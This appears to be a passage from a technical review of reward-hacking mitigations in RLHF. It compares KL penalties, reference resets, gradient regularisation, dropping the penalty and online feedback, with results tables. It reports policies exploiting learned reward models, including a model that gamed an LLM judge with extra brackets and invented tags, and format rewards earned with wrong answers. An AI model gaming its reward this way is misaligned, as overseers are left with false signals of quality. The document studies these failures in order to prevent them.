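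Shared parameters can make some responses worse even when the reward model is perfect. In the theory, the policy can choose separately for each prompt, but Wang and colleagues note that a real language model can't, because the same parameters shape its responses to many prompts. Suppose that headings improve long reports by 2 points and spoil short replies by 1 point, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If the model can only use headings everywhere or nowhere, training will favour using them everywhere, which raises the average true reward by half a point but makes short replies worse.

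Training also stops before it reaches the best penalised policy. If the final policy's penalised objective falls short of the best value by some amount, the guarantee relative to a comparator weakens by the same amount. Developers can still check the finished policy with the central inequality, as long as they use its full, unclipped KL divergence.

### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference policy may be a poor anchor once training has found better responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering the policy towards regions where the reward model is accurate, even if they are far from the reference policy. The method penalises the squared length of the policy gradient, which favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the proxy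 reward.

The argument has three steps. Under certain smoothness assumptions, a flat maximum in the parameters means that small changes to a response seldom change its proxy score sharply. If the true reward never changes sharply between similar responses, any sharp change in the proxy must be an error. The reward model's excess loss on comparisons between the policy's own responses is then at least

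2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and L is the steepest slope of the true reward, not of the density ratio. A sharp pair is two responses within distance δ of each other whose proxy scores differ by more than K, where K exceeds Lδ.

The proof shows that sharpness implies inaccuracy, but not that flatness implies accuracy, so the method could settle in a region where the proxy is flat and wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a meaningful distance between responses. A Wasserstein penalty needs such a distance too, and it is hard to define for text because adding one "not" can reverse an answer while barely changing its wording.

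They first tested reference resets, which make the current policy the new reference every 200 steps. The task was summarising Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as judge. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference summaries.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

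In theory, training to convergence k times with a KL penalty of weight β, resetting the reference to the current policy each time, gives the same policy as training once with weight β/k. But in experiments with Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched resets. A decaying penalty, which kept the original reference and used β/i in the i-th period, did better than a fixed one but worse than resets. Resets and a weaker fixed penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but resets earned clearly more gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets help by leading training to flatter regions.

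The direction of the KL penalty is another possible explanation. These runs put a standard library's KL estimate in the loss, so they probably penalised forward KL. If so, the equivalence with β/k doesn't hold, because each reset multiplies the density ratio by a new factor of β/(λ − r̂), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Repeating the comparison with the KL estimate in the reward would help distinguish the two explanations.

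Gradient regularisation needs a second gradient, computed after a tiny step along the first. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. The next table shows win rates on general instructions for Qwen models of three sizes.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
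| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results. In all three complete runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets won the run with the most accurate reward model, 42.4% to 40.2%. Gradient regularisation looks promising, but unlike a divergence penalty, it does not limit how far the policy moves, so it does not guarantee a minimum true reward.

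### Training without a KL penalty

Several projects that train models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and −1 otherwise. It uses this rule because policies tend to exploit learned reward models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) also uses rule-based rewards and no KL penalty.

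The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists other models trained without a KL penalty, including Skywork-OR1, whose developers found that a KL term pulled the policy back towards the reference and stalled its progress on competition mathematics. But *Logic-RL* (2025) kept a KL term with rule-based rewards, and Ackermann and colleagues report that Kimi K2 also kept the penalty, while GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it.

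*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared the two kinds of reward by training models on arithmetic puzzles without a KL penalty. Performance kept improving with a reward that checked the answer. With a learned reward model, it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy found responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

A learned judge can still make errors when it is given the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems, where the judge was either a rule or a small language model that saw the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

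| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty only hindered training with the rule, but the larger model trained with the judge was useful only when the penalty was applied. Without it, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags.

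Rule-based rewards have errors too, but of another kind. Many add points for following a format, and *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) left that reward out because a model can earn it with wrong answers. A rule that checks only the final answer also gives full marks to a lucky guess. Suppose that 30% of the reference policy's responses are right for good reasons, 10% are right by luck and 60% are wrong. Every f-divergence penalty gives responses with equal scores the same density ratio, so a quarter of the right answers will still be lucky, whatever the shape or strength of the penalty. The penalties differ mainly in how they treat large, rare errors, and this one is bounded and common.

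Ackermann and colleagues also count getting better at easy questions while getting worse at hard ones as reward hacking. On a harder mathematics dataset, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without a penalty, and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with gradient regularisation. But the scoring rule may have scored every answer correctly, and shared parameters could produce the same pattern without any reward error.

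Dropping the penalty can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *APO* (2025) found that a model for text and images did better on mathematical reasoning without a KL penalty but worse on general benchmarks. Shah and colleagues found that training on responses from older versions of the policy became unstable without a KL term, and that the two stable combinations in the earlier table prevented this.

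### New feedback during training

New comparisons can correct the reward model as the policy changes. Wu and colleagues analyse a method that, in each round, collects one comparison between a response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, refits the reward model, adds a bonus for responses whose rewards are still uncertain, and updates the policy.

They prove that total regret over T rounds grows only logarithmically for every f-divergence in a broad class. The key step is that a reward error lowers the penalised objective only in proportion to its square. If the error shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, its square shrinks like 1/t, and the sum over T rounds grows like log T. (For linear rewards, another factor in the bound also grows like log T, so the total is closer to the square of log T.)

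The penalty's shape affects only a constant in the bound, but that constant can be huge. It equals the largest value of 1/(L · f″(L)) over all responses and all reward functions under consideration, where L is the density ratio.

- For KL, it is exactly 1.
- For KL plus chi-squared, it is the largest value of 1/(1 + 2L). This is always below 1 but close to it if the policy makes any response very rare, so the guaranteed advantage over KL may be tiny.
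- For forward KL, it is the highest density ratio itself. If a one-in-a-million response scores 1 point above the rest and β is 0.1, that is about 900,000.

Pure chi-squared falls outside the theorem because it can reduce a response's probability to zero, and the constant would then be infinite.

In small simulations with ten possible actions, KL plus chi-squared came closer to its own optimum than KL did to its own. However, regret in the theory is the gap between a policy and the best policy under the same penalty. A very strong penalty can have low regret because even its best policy stays near the reference, so these results don't show which penalty earns the most true reward.

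New feedback can also reverse the usual advantage of chi-squared over KL. In the example of the one-in-a-million response overrated by 20 points, the KL policy gives the response so often that raters catch the mistake in the next batch of comparisons. The chi-squared policy has only about a 2% chance of giving it in 1,000 comparisons. Missing the response does little harm if it is bad, but if it is excellent, raters discover it in one round with the KL policy and probably don't with the chi-squared policy. The penalty's shape therefore matters less if raters check each new policy before anyone relies on it and a mistake wastes only one round.

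This correction works only if the raters can recognise the error. Wu and colleagues assume that comparisons reflect the true reward and that the reward model can represent it. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more comparisons will reinforce the mistake, and limiting how far the policy moves remains the main protection.
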